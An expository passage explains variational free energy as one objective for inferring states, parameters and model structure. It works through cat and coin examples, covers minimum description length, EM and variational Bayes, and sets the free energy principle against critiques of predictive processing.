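# Free energy as a single objective for inference and model selection

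## Free energy, model evidence and the three kinds of unknown

Variational free energy is a statistical quantity that scores a guess about the hidden causes of some data, with lower scores for better guesses. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers minimise it when Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, would take too much computation to apply exactly. It can also rank rival models, because the free energy of the best possible guess measures how improbable the data were under the model behind that guess. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have built a theory of brains and living things, the free energy principle, around this quantity. Its advocates hold that perceiving, learning and settling on the form of one's model of the world all serve the single objective of minimising free energy.

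### The model and its unknowns

*Free energy* (Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff, 2022) introduces the subject with the example of a cat that is always in either the kitchen or the bedroom, and always either meowing or purring. Its owner has recorded that it is in the kitchen meowing 40% of the time, in the kitchen purring 20%, in the bedroom meowing 10% and in the bedroom purring 30%. These four numbers make up a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over observations (the sounds) and the hidden quantities that cause them (the rooms). It is called "generative" because one can draw simulated data from it.

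Now the owner, sitting in the living room, hears a meow. Before the sound, the probability that the cat was in the kitchen was 0.6, based on the tally. This is the prior. The probability after the sound is the posterior. To get it, Bayes' rule divides the probability that the cat is in the kitchen and meows (0.4) by the total probability of a meow (0.5), which gives 0.8.

The divisor is the model evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the data once its hidden quantities are averaged out. The negative logarithm of the evidence is called surprise. With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The meow has a surprise of 0.69 nats. For the cat, finding the evidence takes one addition. Free energy is a way to avoid the sum in models with many interacting hidden quantities, where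 the sum can have too many terms for any computer or become an integral that nobody can solve.

The cat's present location is a latent state, a hidden quantity that changes from moment to moment. The percentages in the tally are parameters, which stay fixed or drift slowly. This owner takes them as known, but someone with a new cat would have to estimate them. The model's structure is which variables it contains, how many values they take and which depend on which. For example, the model may need a third room, or a link between the time of day and the meowing. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) treat all three as things for an agent to infer. They call inferring states perception, inferring parameters learning, and inferring structure structure learning. They add that much of the literature on graphical models does not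 separate states from parameters. The separation is useful when data arrive over time.

### Two ways of writing free energy

Write x for the data and z for whatever is hidden. The model supplies p(x, z). Since the exact posterior p(z | x) is out of reach, the analyst works with a tractable stand-in, q(z), the approximate posterior. The variational free energy is

F = Σ q(z) ln [ q(z) / p(x, z) ]

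where the sum runs over every value of z (for continuous quantities it becomes an integral). Nothing in the formula requires the evidence.

To see what the formula measures, compare it with the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ r) = Σ q(z) ln [ q(z) / r(z) ]

The KL divergence is zero when q and r are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping q and r can change its value. F has almost the same form, but its reference function p(x, z), with x fixed at the observed data, sums over z to the evidence rather than to one. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, therefore describe F as an extension of the KL divergence to unnormalised reference functions.

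The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting p(x, z). Splitting it into posterior times evidence, p(z | x) p(x), gives the first decomposition:

F = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z | x) ) − ln p(x)

The second term does not contain q, so any change to q that lowers F must lower the divergence from q to the exact posterior by the same amount, even though the analyst never computes that posterior. Because a KL divergence cannot be negative, F is an upper bound on surprise, −ln p(x), and the divergence is the gap between them. Machine-learning researchers usually maximise −F instead, which they call the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

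If q can be any distribution, F is smallest when q equals the exact posterior, and the gap closes. Gershman (2019) concludes in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* that unrestricted free energy minimisation is Bayesian inference and makes no predictions of its own. The practical gain comes from restricting q. One common restriction, the mean-field approximation, treats the hidden quantities as independent of one another. Another assumes q is Gaussian. The exact posterior then usually lies outside the permitted set, so some gap remains, which can in principle change how models rank.

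Splitting p(x, z) the other way, into likelihood times prior, p(x | z) p(z), gives the second decomposition:

F = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) − Σ q(z) ln p(x | z)

The first term is complexity, which measures how far beliefs have moved from the prior. The second is accuracy, the expected log probability of the data under q. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy. For discrete data, accuracy is at most zero, so a good fit gives a negative number close to zero.

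The cat example shows the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. An owner who ignores the meow and still believes there is a 60% chance that the cat is in the kitchen has zero complexity but an accuracy of −0.80, so the free energy F is 0.80 nats. An owner who becomes certain that the cat is in the kitchen improves the accuracy to −0.41, but complexity rises to 0.51 and F to 0.92. At the correct belief of 80%, complexity is 0.09, accuracy is −0.60, and F is 0.69, which equals the surprise of a meow.

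The name "complexity" is slightly misleading, because the term does not count parameters. A model with a thousand parameters would have zero complexity if the data left every one at its prior. Mann and colleagues call the term a penalty for overfitting, meaning that q fits the latest observation at the expense of what is generally the case. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) keeps the usual name and describes the term as a penalty on any q that diverges widely from the prior.

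### Ten tosses of a coin

In the cat example, only a state was unknown. A coin example introduces an unknown parameter and a choice of structure, and its sums are small enough to compute exactly.

Someone tosses a coin ten times and records a particular sequence with 8 heads and 2 tails. Under model A, the coin is fair. Under model B, the probability of heads is an unknown parameter θ, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the tosses. The models differ in structure because B has a parameter that A lacks.

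Model A gives any sequence of ten tosses the probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. Because the model has no hidden quantities, q has nothing to range over, so complexity is zero and F is ln 1024, or 6.93 nats.

For model B, the probability of the sequence at a given bias is θ⁸(1 − θ)². Integrating this over the uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives 8! × 2! / 11!, or 1/495. Counting gives the same figure. Before any toss, all eleven possible counts of heads are equally probable under B, at 1/11 each, and 45 equally probable sequences contain exactly eight heads, so each has probability 1/(11 × 45), or 1/495. At the exact posterior, F is therefore ln 495, or 6.20 nats.

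That posterior has density 495 θ⁸(1 − θ)², with its peak at 0.8 and its mean at 0.75. Under it, the average of ln θ is −0.302 and the average of ln(1 − θ) is −1.520, so the accuracy is 8(−0.302) + 2(−1.520) = −5.456. The complexity, or KL divergence from the posterior to the uniform prior, is 0.749. Complexity minus accuracy is 6.205, which equals the negative log evidence.

Other choices of q do worse. The table compares the exact posterior with two of them. One ignores the tosses, and the other is far too confident, because it is the posterior we would get after 80 heads in 100 tosses.

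| Choice of q in model B | Complexity | Accuracy | F | Bound gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The uniform prior, unchanged | 0 | −10.00 | 10.00 | 3.80 |
| The exact posterior | 0.75 | −5.46 | 6.20 | 0 |
| The overconfident posterior | 1.81 | −5.05 | 6.86 | 0.66 |

The overconfident q fits the data best of the three, but its free energy is higher than that of the q in the middle row because its extra complexity outweighs the gain in fit. The first use of free energy is to find that middle q by holding the model fixed and varying q until F stops falling.

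The second use is to compare the minimum free energies of A and B. B's is lower by 0.73 nats, so the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two models' evidences (1024/495), is e^0.73 ≈ 2.07 in favour of B. If the two models were equally plausible at the outset, B now has a probability of 0.674. The comparison needs a good q, however. With the q in the top row, B's free energy would be 10.00 against A's 6.93, which would reverse the ranking.

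A factor of two is weak support, which may seem odd when the tosses are so lopsided. The single best-fitting bias, 0.8, gives the sequence a probability of about 1/149, nearly seven times what a fair coin gives it. But B also allows for coins that almost always land tails, and averaging over them lowers its evidence. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, explains that a flexible model has to spread its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to each one. A simpler model that fits about as well therefore has higher evidence, without any extra rule in favour of simplicity. If the sequence had contained five heads, B's evidence would have been 1/2772, and A's would have been 2.7 times as large.

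MacKay's chapter calls fitting a model the first level of inference and comparing models the second. The evidence is a normalising constant that most people ignore at the first level, but it determines the ranking of models at the second. MacKay also warns against confusing model comparison with model choice. An ideal Bayesian would predict the next toss from both models, weighting each by its probability, rather than pick B and forget A. This gives a probability of heads of 0.67, between A's 0.50 and B's 0.75.

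One can also fold the second level into the first. Treat the label of the model, m, as one more hidden quantity, with a prior of one half on each value, and let q cover m as well as θ. With each model's own q at its best, the free energy becomes

F = KL( q(m) ‖ p(m) ) + Σ q(m) F(m)

where F(m) is 6.93 for A and 6.20 for B. The minimum lies at a probability of 0.674 for B, the same answer as before, and its value is 6.50 nats, the surprise of the tosses under an even mixture of the two models. Comparing minima and minimising over m are thus the same calculation in two arrangements, but they are different things for an agent to do. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) separates inference that averages over models from inference about which model is right, and notes that the second requires a free energy with an approximate posterior over models in it. Its own scheme updates beliefs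 about models afterwards, so that an agent need not juggle several models while it acts and learns.

The coin example has no latent states, but we can add some. Suppose a bag holds two coins with different biases, and before each toss someone secretly picks one to use. The coin used on each toss is then a latent state, the two biases are parameters, and the number of coins in the bag is part of the model's structure.

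### Why it is not the free energy of physics

The name comes from thermodynamics. Helmholtz free energy is E − TS, a system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy, and it measures the most work that one can extract from the system at constant temperature and volume. Physicists measure it in joules. Variational free energy has a third form that looks similar:

F = Σ q(z) [ −ln p(x, z) ] − H(q)

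The first term, called the "energy" by analogy with physics, is the average improbability of the data and their causes taken together. H(q), the entropy of q, measures how spread out q is. For the cat, at the correct posterior, the energy is 1.19 nats and the entropy is 0.50, so the difference is again 0.69.

Physicists used variational methods to approximate systems whose statistics they could not compute, and in those systems the probability of a state did depend on its physical energy. Mann and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton and others in machine learning were using "free energy" in a purely statistical sense by 1989 at the latest. The physical and statistical formulas coincide if one defines the energy of a state as the negative log of its joint probability with the data and sets the temperature to one. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*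 (2026) still points out this formal relation. Gottwald and Braun insist that the two quantities are nonetheless distinct, with the same mathematical form but different motivations.

So a brain that lowers its variational free energy does not necessarily burn less glucose. Da Costa and colleagues do suggest that complexity can serve as a proxy for how much computation inference requires and, through Landauer's principle (a physical lower limit on the heat released by erasing information), for how much energy it uses. That is an additional claim about physical machinery and needs its own support.

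### The principle, the framework and the theory of the brain

Writers on free energy switch loosely between three names that stand for different things. Mann and colleagues, for instance, use "active inference" for the whole enterprise and call the free energy principle its most famous tenet.

The free energy principle is the broadest. It holds that if a system keeps itself intact over time, one can describe its behaviour as if it were minimising variational free energy, with the states of its senses as the data. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, states it in this "as if" form. Mann and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated agent that dies if its surface temperature reaches 4 units above or below zero. The distribution p gives most probability to moderate temperatures and none to fatal ones. An agent that warms itself when cold and cools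 itself when warm keeps its free energy, F, at around 2 nats. If the agent acts at random, its temperature reaches 4 after 80 steps and F becomes infinite. Mann and colleagues concede that the result is rather banal, since p gives unsurvivable states a probability of zero by definition. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that Friston himself regards the principle as a mathematical construct for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. On that reading, no observation could refute it.

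Active inference is the modelling framework tied to the principle. A researcher writes down a generative model for a particular agent, then simulates the agent's perception and learning as minimising F, and its choice of actions as minimising expected free energy, a related score for the future. These commitments are specific enough to be wrong, so *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* classes active inference as a falsifiable process theory. It also records some researchers' complaint that the theory's predictions differ too little from those of its rivals. Because everything the simulated agent does follows from its generative model, as Da Costa and colleagues stress, the model's structure is important to the framework. They call the choice of model an open problem.

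Predictive processing is the theory that higher levels of the cortex send predictions to lower levels, lower levels send back only the errors, and the brain adjusts its estimates until the errors are small. The underlying technique, predictive coding, began in communications engineering in the 1950s, and neuroscientists were testing it as an account of vision in the 1980s and 1990s, before the free energy principle existed. In the early 2000s Friston argued that a network of this kind could carry out variational inference. But free energy minimisation does not by itself imply predictive coding. Gershman lists four further assumptions it needs: a hierarchical generative model, an approximate posterior made of independent bell curves, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and minimisation by gradient descent (repeated small steps downhill). If any of these were different, a brain might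 minimise free energy using quite different signals.

Evidence therefore affects the three differently. If experiments found no neurons that carry prediction errors, predictive processing would be in serious trouble and active inference modellers would need another account of how neurons do the computation, but the free energy principle would be unaffected. Mann and colleagues attribute much of the confusion in the field to a failure to separate mathematical claims, empirical claims about particular mechanisms, and general claims about all brains or all organisms. A proof that F bounds surprise establishes a mathematical claim but does not by itself support claims of the other two kinds.

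A statistician can compare two models of a coin without any of these theories. The theories add the idea that a brain, or an organism, does something similar throughout its life, with one objective. The coin example makes this idea attractive. Fitting B changed q within a fixed model, while comparing A with B changed the model, and folding m into q combined the two into a single minimisation. But that minimisation covered only a list of models that somebody had already drawn up, and MacKay is blunt that Bayes' theorem gives no way to invent new ones. An agent might also minimise F over its latent states within a second and over its structure across years, by mechanisms that share only the formula that describes them. It is therefore hard to pin down what is single about the objective: the formula, the number, the procedure that lowers it, or the system that carries out the procedure.

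## The case for one objective over states, parameters and structure

Proponents of a single objective for perception, learning and model selection argue that states, parameters and structure, though different in kind, are all unknowns. For example, a cat's owner who hears a sound might have to infer where the cat is (a state), how often it meows in the kitchen (a parameter) and whether there is a third room (structure). Free energy can score these guesses together, so a reduction of one nat counts the same whichever part it comes from. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers gradually reached this position between about 1990 and 2003, as they included more of the model in the approximate posterior q.

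### Free energy as the length of a message

The early work was about compression. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total message when a sender describes the model and then its errors on the data. By Shannon's coding theorem, an event of probability p takes about −log p to send, in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Under model A, the fair coin, the ten tosses take exactly ten bits, one per toss.

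In 1993, Hinton and van Camp applied the principle to neural networks, whose parameters are the weights on their connections, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagined a sender and a receiver who can both see the inputs, though only the sender can see the correct outputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and the corrections needed to turn its outputs into the correct ones. Precise weights take many bits to send, so Hinton and van Camp replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution. A broader distribution takes fewer bits to send but makes the outputs noisier, which lengthens the corrections. Training minimizes the combined length of the weights and corrections.

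Bits-back coding explains why a vague weight adds little to the message length, even though the sender must transmit a definite number. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw an exact value from q, sends that value using a code based on a prior that both parties agreed on beforehand, and then sends the corrections. The receiver now has all the data, so it can rerun the sender's training procedure to reproduce q and work out which random bits led to that draw. Since the receiver has recovered those bits as well, the sender subtracts them from the message length. On average, the net length for the weights is the KL divergence from q to the prior, which is the complexity term, and the length of the corrections is minus the accuracy. The average net length of the whole message is therefore F.

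For model B, the coin with an unknown bias, the exact posterior gives a net code length of 1.08 bits for the bias and 7.87 bits for the tosses, or 8.95 bits in total. This is about one bit shorter than the code length for model A, and the difference is the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor of 2.07. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the bits-back trick to Wallace in 1990 and explains that the same cost function can be read as a code length, as the misfit of an approximate posterior, or as a bound on model evidence.

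*Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, by Hinton and Zemel, applies the argument to latent states. An autoencoder is a network that turns an input into a code and rebuilds the input from it. If two codes for the same picture are equally good, a sender who picks between them at random saves one bit. If the ideal distribution over codes takes too much computation, the sender can use a simpler one, but the message grows by the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is the gap in the bound, measured in bits.

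Hinton and Zemel's test data were 200 small pictures of curves, each generated from five random heights. One network had four groups of six hidden units, and each group learned to describe one segment of the curve. For new pictures, it needed about 7 bits for the code and 18 for the errors. A network with all 24 units in a single group needed 4 and 36. Hinton and Zemel thus used F both to train each network and to compare the two architectures. They acknowledged that the bits needed to describe the network itself are generally very important, but left them out on the assumption that a description sent only once becomes negligible with enough data. Hinton and van Camp did count the bits for the weights but took the architecture as agreed in advance, so neither paper included structure in the message.

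### Tightening the bound and moving it

Expectation maximisation (EM) was already a standard way to fit a model with latent states. The E step infers the latent states from the data and the current parameters. The M step then picks the parameters that best fit the data, given those inferences, and the cycle repeats. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both steps maximise one function, which resembles negative free energy. The E step maximises it over the distribution of the unobserved variables, and the M step over the parameters. Because the steps share a function, neither has to be complete before the other begins. Neal and Hinton tried a version that updates the distribution for one unobserved variable in each E step, and it converged faster than standard EM on a mixture problem.

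The bag of two coins illustrates the two steps. Suppose it produced the same ten tosses, with each coin equally likely to be picked before every toss. We first guess that the biases are 0.6 and 0.5, and that each toss has an even chance of having come from either coin. The E step revises those chances, giving a probability of 0.55 that a head came from the first coin and 0.44 that a tail did. The M step then re-estimates the biases as 0.83 and 0.77.

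| Stage | F | Surprise of the tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 6.43 | 6.38 |
| After the E step | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| After the M step | 5.02 | 5.00 |
| After a second E step | 5.00 | 5.00 |

F falls at every stage, but for different reasons. An E step changes only q, so the model gives the tosses the same probability as before, and F moves closer to a fixed surprise. The M step replaces the model with one under which the tosses are less surprising, which changes the evidence that F bounds. Changing a model's prior or structure does the same. Most of the argument over unification is about this difference between changing q and changing the model.

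When q has a restricted form, a change of model can lower F by shrinking the gap between F and the surprise, while the surprise itself barely changes. Hinton and Zemel noticed this in their autoencoders, where minimizing the wasted bits moves the network towards weights for which the ideal distribution nearly has the simple form that the sender already uses.

If a researcher may change the model freely, low free energy is no longer evidence of a good model. The bag ends at 5.00 nats, well below the 6.20 of model B and the 6.93 of model A, because EM chose its biases after looking at the tosses and the free energy includes no penalty for that choice. A model under which this exact sequence was certain would have a free energy of zero. Hinton and van Camp ran into a mild version of the problem when they fitted the mean and variance of the prior over weights to the data. "This is a funny kind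 of prior!" they wrote. They added that one could make Bayesian sense of it by putting a further prior on the mean and variance, which would account for the description length of those two numbers. In practice they ignored that length to avoid having to invent the further prior.

### Making the model one more unknown

The general remedy is to treat anything that was being chosen to fit the data as unknown, give it a prior and extend q to cover it. The evidence then averages over it and no longer changes when beliefs about it change.

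Beal (2003), in *Variational Bayesian Theory*, extends the single objective to parameters. In ordinary EM the M step returns a single best value for each parameter, but in the variational Bayesian version it returns a distribution. Because q now includes the parameters, both steps either tighten a bound on the same evidence or leave it unchanged. States and parameters become almost interchangeable in the equations. The difference Beal finds is that the number of states grows with the data, while the number of parameters stays the same. The old difficulty now arises with the prior over parameters, because tuning it raises the evidence itself, as the M step did in ordinary EM. Beal notes that one can also put priors on the prior's settings and average over them.

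Attias (1999), *Inferring Parameters and Structure of Latent Variable Models by Variational Bayes*, had already extended the same treatment to structure. Attias starts with a set of candidate structures, each with a prior probability and its own prior over parameters. A single distribution q covers the structure, parameters and states, and a single bound applies to the probability of the data averaged over all the candidate structures. Attias keeps the calculations feasible by making states and parameters independent under q within each structure.

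His analysis of large samples also shows when the complexity term does come close to counting parameters. For a large number of observations N, the term is about half of ln N for every parameter, plus an amount that depends on the prior. With a flat prior and exact inference of the states, this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between models. The approximation is good even for ten tosses. The best-fitting bias has a surprise of 5.00, half of ln 10 is 1.15, and the total of 6.16 is close to model B's exact 6.20.

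Practical evidence supports using the bound this way. Beal found that it scored structures better than BIC and another common approximation did. It reached a given accuracy in less than 1% of the computing time needed by the sampling method used as the gold standard.

### How the gap divides into three

Da Costa and colleagues have put the unified objective in its most explicit form. Write x for the data, s for the states, θ for the parameters and m for the structure. Any joint distribution over the three unknowns factorises as

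q(m, θ, s) = q(m) q(θ | m) q(s | m, θ)

This is only the chain rule of probability and restricts nothing. The exact posterior factorises in the same way, into p(m | x), p(θ | m, x) and p(s | m, θ, x). The bound gap is the average, under q, of the log of the first product divided by the second. The log of a product is a sum, so the gap breaks into three pieces and F becomes

F = KL( q(m) ‖ p(m | x) )
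 + the average over q(m) of KL( q(θ | m) ‖ p(θ | m, x) )
 + the average over q(m, θ) of KL( q(s | m, θ) ‖ p(s | m, θ, x) )
 − ln p(x)

The first line is the error in beliefs about structure, the second is the error in beliefs about parameters, and the third is the error in beliefs about states. Active inference calls reducing the first structure learning, reducing the second learning, and reducing the third perception. None of the three can be negative, so all of them can reach zero together if q can take any form. Under Attias's restriction they usually cannot, because a q that ignores how beliefs about states depend on the parameters leaves some error in the third line however long one optimises.

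The last term, −ln p(x), is the surprise after averaging over states, parameters and structures. It does not contain q, so it sets a fixed lower bound on the free energy. Deciding that the coin is probably bent has the same status as deciding that the cat is probably in the kitchen, because each revises a belief and brings the free energy closer to that bound. This is the main mathematical argument for a single objective.

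The coin has no latent states, so only two of the terms apply. To find the best beliefs about structure, group the free energy by model:

F = Σ q(m) [ F(m) − ln p(m) ] − H( q(m) )

This has the form of an average energy minus an entropy, and Hinton and van Camp borrow a lemma from statistical mechanics that gives the minimum. Each option should have a probability proportional to e raised to minus its energy. When the prior over models is even, it cancels, and

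q(m) = e^(−F(m)) / Σ e^(−F(m′))

where the sum runs over all the models. Machine-learning researchers call this function a softmax. For the coin, it gives B the same probability of 0.674 as before. Of the minimum F of 6.50 nats, 6.44 is the average free energy of the two models, and 0.06 is the complexity cost of moving from even odds to 0.674. In bits the message is 9.38 long. A sender who simply named model B (one bit) and then used it (8.95 bits) would need 9.95, and staying vague about the model recovers the difference.

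Putting everything in one sum also means that a mistake in one place affects others. Suppose the reasoner keeps the uniform prior over the bias in model B instead of learning from the tosses. B's free energy is then 10.00, and the softmax gives B a probability of only 0.044. The total gap is 1.08 nats, with 0.91 in the structure term and 0.17 in the parameter term, even though the only mistake was about a parameter. Giving B a low probability avoids most of the penalty for handling B badly, but it leaves the reasoner with a wrong belief about the coin.

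### What the move requires

Absorbing structure into q requires a set of structures and a prior over them, both specified at the start. The prior stops a model that makes the observed sequence certain from automatically having the lowest total free energy. Suppose the candidates are 1,024 models, each making a different sequence of ten tosses certain, and all are equally probable beforehand. After the tosses, the one model consistent with the data has a free energy of zero. But moving q from a uniform distribution over the 1,024 models to that one adds a complexity of ln 1024, or 6.93 nats, so the total equals the fair coin's free energy. The overfitting now occurs in the choice between models rather than inside a model, and the prior penalizes it there.

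Changing the set of models also changes the minimum of F. Suppose that, after the tosses, someone adds to A and B a third model in which the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and gives each of the three a prior of one third. The minimum of F drops from 6.50 to 5.73 nats, but only because the new model was written to match data already seen, not because inference about the coin has improved. A prior over sets of models could cover this choice too, but that prior would then be the fixed starting point. The unified objective always takes some outermost model as given and covers the choices inside it.

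Much practical work skips the distribution over structures and picks the structure with the highest evidence. Da Costa and colleagues show that this is the special case in which the prior over structures is uniform and q(m) puts all its probability on one structure. For the coin, committing to B gives a free energy of 6.20 nats plus ln 2 for moving off even odds, a total of 6.90. That is 0.39 nats more than the best distribution over both structures gives. Assuming a uniform prior can matter more than committing to one structure. If only one coin in twenty were bent in the way that B describes, B's probability after the tosses would be 0.10, and picking it for its higher evidence would be a mistake.

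Da Costa and colleagues add that two structures may give the data the same likelihood no matter how much data there is, so settling on one risks overfitting. For example, if someone redraws the coin from the bag before every toss, coins with biases of 0.83 and 0.77 produce heads at the same rate as a single coin with a bias of 0.80. Nobody could tell the two cases apart, however many tosses they saw. A reasoner with a distribution over structures can keep representing both.

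### From statistics to brains

The argument so far does not depend on brains. *Free-energy and the brain* (Friston and Stephan, 2007) connected it to them by proposing that a system's state and structure together encode a probabilistic model of its environment. Minimising free energy could then explain both the brain's dynamics and its structure. "Structure" now means the brain's anatomy, where before it meant the variables in a model. This change of meaning is harmless only if the brain's wiring corresponds to the dependencies in a generative model, which is an empirical question.

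Model selection was not a main aim of this early programme. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law* (2025), written by an outsider to the programme, lists the three problems that Friston wanted to solve by minimising one quantity: how organisms resist disorder, how brains perceive and learn, and how they choose actions. Other writers have since added structural change at several scales. *Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry*, a 2024 review, describes free energy minimisation as shaping neural connections through learning, anatomy through development, and phenotypes through evolution.

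In *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues that minimising free energy is the brain's one overall function, as pumping blood is the heart's. A heart behaves differently in sleep and in exercise but pumps blood in both, and Hohwy thinks the brain's many activities have the same kind of unity. He describes four ways to reduce prediction error over the long run and compares each to something a scientist does. In perception, the brain revises its hypothesis, as a scientist does when results don't fit. In action, it holds the hypothesis fixed and changes what it senses, as a scientist controls the conditions of an experiment. In attention, it gives more weight to signals it expects to be precise, as a scientist seeks out the most precise measurements. The fourth is model selection, which Hohwy identifies with reducing the complexity of the brain's models. A scientist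 prefers a simpler theory even when a more elaborate one fits the current data better, because the elaborate one has probably fitted the noise.

Hohwy uses sleep as an example. He suggests that the sleeping brain has no trustworthy sensory input against which to measure accuracy, so it works on reducing complexity, using data it generates itself. This interpretation, which he takes from earlier work by Hobson and Friston, fits the theory, but he does not offer it as a test the theory could have failed.

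Hohwy gives two reasons for treating complexity reduction as model selection: simpler models generalise better, and when something new happens, one should choose the explanation that changes one's earlier beliefs the least. The complexity term in F measures the second. A reasoner can bring it to zero by refusing to learn from the tosses within model B, but that doesn't select a model. Choosing the simpler model means moving to A, and complexity supports that choice only when one minimises each model's free energy and then compares the totals. Hohwy's mapping holds if the brain has beliefs about structures as well as beliefs within them; otherwise, reducing complexity only makes the brain slower to change its mind.

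### Different speeds for different unknowns

People recognise a face in a fraction of a second, take weeks to learn a new colleague's habits, and may need years to learn a new way of classifying people. If all three processes minimise the same quantity, we need to explain why they happen at such different rates.

Da Costa and colleagues reply that the rate of each inference depends on how much data it needs. They propose that perception runs fastest, then learning, then structure learning, and finally Bayesian model reduction, which simplifies a model the agent already has. One toss of a coin from the bag gives some evidence about which coin produced it, but estimating either coin's bias well takes many tosses. Beal's distinction between states and parameters supports the same conclusion, because each observation brings new states, while the parameters stay the same and are inferred from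 all the observations together.

In a simulation, one can separate the timescales by giving beliefs about structure a much lower learning rate than beliefs about parameters, and those a much lower rate than beliefs about states. More often, programmers update states after every observation, parameters after a small batch and structure after a larger batch, and simplify the model after a still larger one. Physicists call this kind of scheme, in which fast quantities settle while slow ones barely move, an adiabatic approximation. Neal and Hinton showed that a partial update of one unknown still improves the shared function, so the updates can optimise a single objective without being simultaneous or equally frequent.

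Da Costa and colleagues say there is empirical evidence for the separation in the brain, but the evidence gets weaker as the processes get slower. It is reasonably good for perception and learning. Neurons plausibly encode beliefs about states in their firing rates, which change quickly, and beliefs about parameters in the strengths of the connections between them, which change much more slowly. For structure, they only ask whether patterns of connectivity between populations of neurons might encode it and change more slowly still. They call it plausible that model reduction corresponds to the pruning of connections during development and across the sleep-wake cycle. They also wonder whether the small number of objects people can hold in mind at once is a sign that the brain considers only a few structures at a time.

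*A Hierarchy of Time-Scales and the Brain* reviews evidence that the cortex is organized by timescale, with the lowest levels following rapid changes in sensation and the highest following slow changes in context. This supports the general idea that brains track the world at several timescales. But a slowly changing context, such as being at a party, is still a latent state, so a brain could have a hierarchy of fast and slow states without ever revising the structure of its model.

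Even complete evidence for the proposed ordering would not show whether the levels share an objective. Any system that learns from data needs more of it to establish how many coins are in a bag than to guess which one was drawn, even if the system minimises a different quantity at each level. A trade-off between levels, like the one in the coin calculation, would be stronger evidence. If the objective is shared, people who have trouble learning the parameters of one kind of model should come to favour a rival structure, by roughly the amount the extra free energy implies.

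## The case that shared mathematics is not a shared explanation

Sceptics about free energy can accept that a single objective covers beliefs about states, parameters and structure, but they doubt that it explains how any creature perceives, learns or changes its model of the world. Astronomers use least squares to fit orbits and economists use it to fit wages, but that doesn't mean planets and labour markets work in the same way. The sceptics suspect free energy's advocates of making a similar mistake by treating shared mathematics as a shared explanation.

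Most of the detailed criticism is of predictive processing, and the critics often leave the free energy principle aside because one can accept predictive processing without it. Their objections therefore need some adjusting before they apply to a single objective for inference and model selection.

### What a unified theory needs

The philosopher Philip Kitcher held that a theory unifies when it derives descriptions of many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Litwin and Miłkowski (2020), in *Unification by Fiat*, expand this into four tests. A unified theory should be general, covering every phenomenon in its domain, and simple, using few principles. It should be homogeneous, meaning that its parts are connected. A theory that joined a law of gravity to a theory of inflation would fail this test, because no single observation could count against both halves. It should also be systematic,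 with an organised body of principles for the different classes of phenomena or levels of explanation.

Litwin and Miłkowski also distinguish theories from frameworks and toolboxes. A toolbox is a set of computational methods, like a software package. A framework is a structure with little content of its own, into which researchers insert particular theories. A theory makes claims that could turn out false. They conclude that predictive processing "remains a computational framework at best", and attribute this mostly to its lack of homogeneity. Its generality is also in doubt. According to *The Problems with Prediction*, some proponents take the theory to explain how living things organise themselves, while others limit it to the brain or a few brain functions.

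### One word for several things

Litwin and Miłkowski's main example is the word "precision", which in statistics means the reciprocal of a variance. Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with a variance of 1, and a thermometer reads 22. If the reading also has a variance of 1, the best estimate is 21. If the reading's variance is 0.25 instead, its precision is four times as high and the best estimate is 21.6. In predictive processing, precision likewise determines how far each prediction error changes a belief, throughout the brain.

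Calling a precise signal "salient", or saying that the system has "confidence" in it, is harmless if both words mean only that the signal carries weight. But Litwin and Miłkowski find that modellers go from claims about weight to claims about feelings. A model of driving equates high precision with feelings of confidence and trust. A theory of autism uses high precision to mean both a child's attention to social cues and the salience of a mother's face. In one passage of that theory, salience captures attention, while in another, attention enhances salience. A flashing advertisement is salient but tells us little, and a statistician can give a reading great weight without feeling anything about it. If "precision" changes its meaning from model to model, a single quantity only seems to explain all these experiences.

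Modellers could fix this by specifying which signals, at which level, produce which experience. Litwin and Miłkowski acknowledge that researchers have sketched such a mechanism for attention, though not for salience or confidence. Advocates of the single objective run the same risk when they infer the structure of the cortex from the structure of a model.

### Rules that modellers break and data that fit anything

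Equivocation matters more when models built on the theory break its rules, as Litwin and Miłkowski argue leading models of schizophrenia do. Most people who look into the hollow side of a mask see a face that bulges outwards. People with schizophrenia are less prone to this illusion, which suggests that their prior expectations are weak. Hallucinations, however, seem to require expectations strong enough to override the senses. Modellers reconciled the two findings by proposing that strong priors at high levels of the brain's hierarchy compensate for weak ones at low levels.

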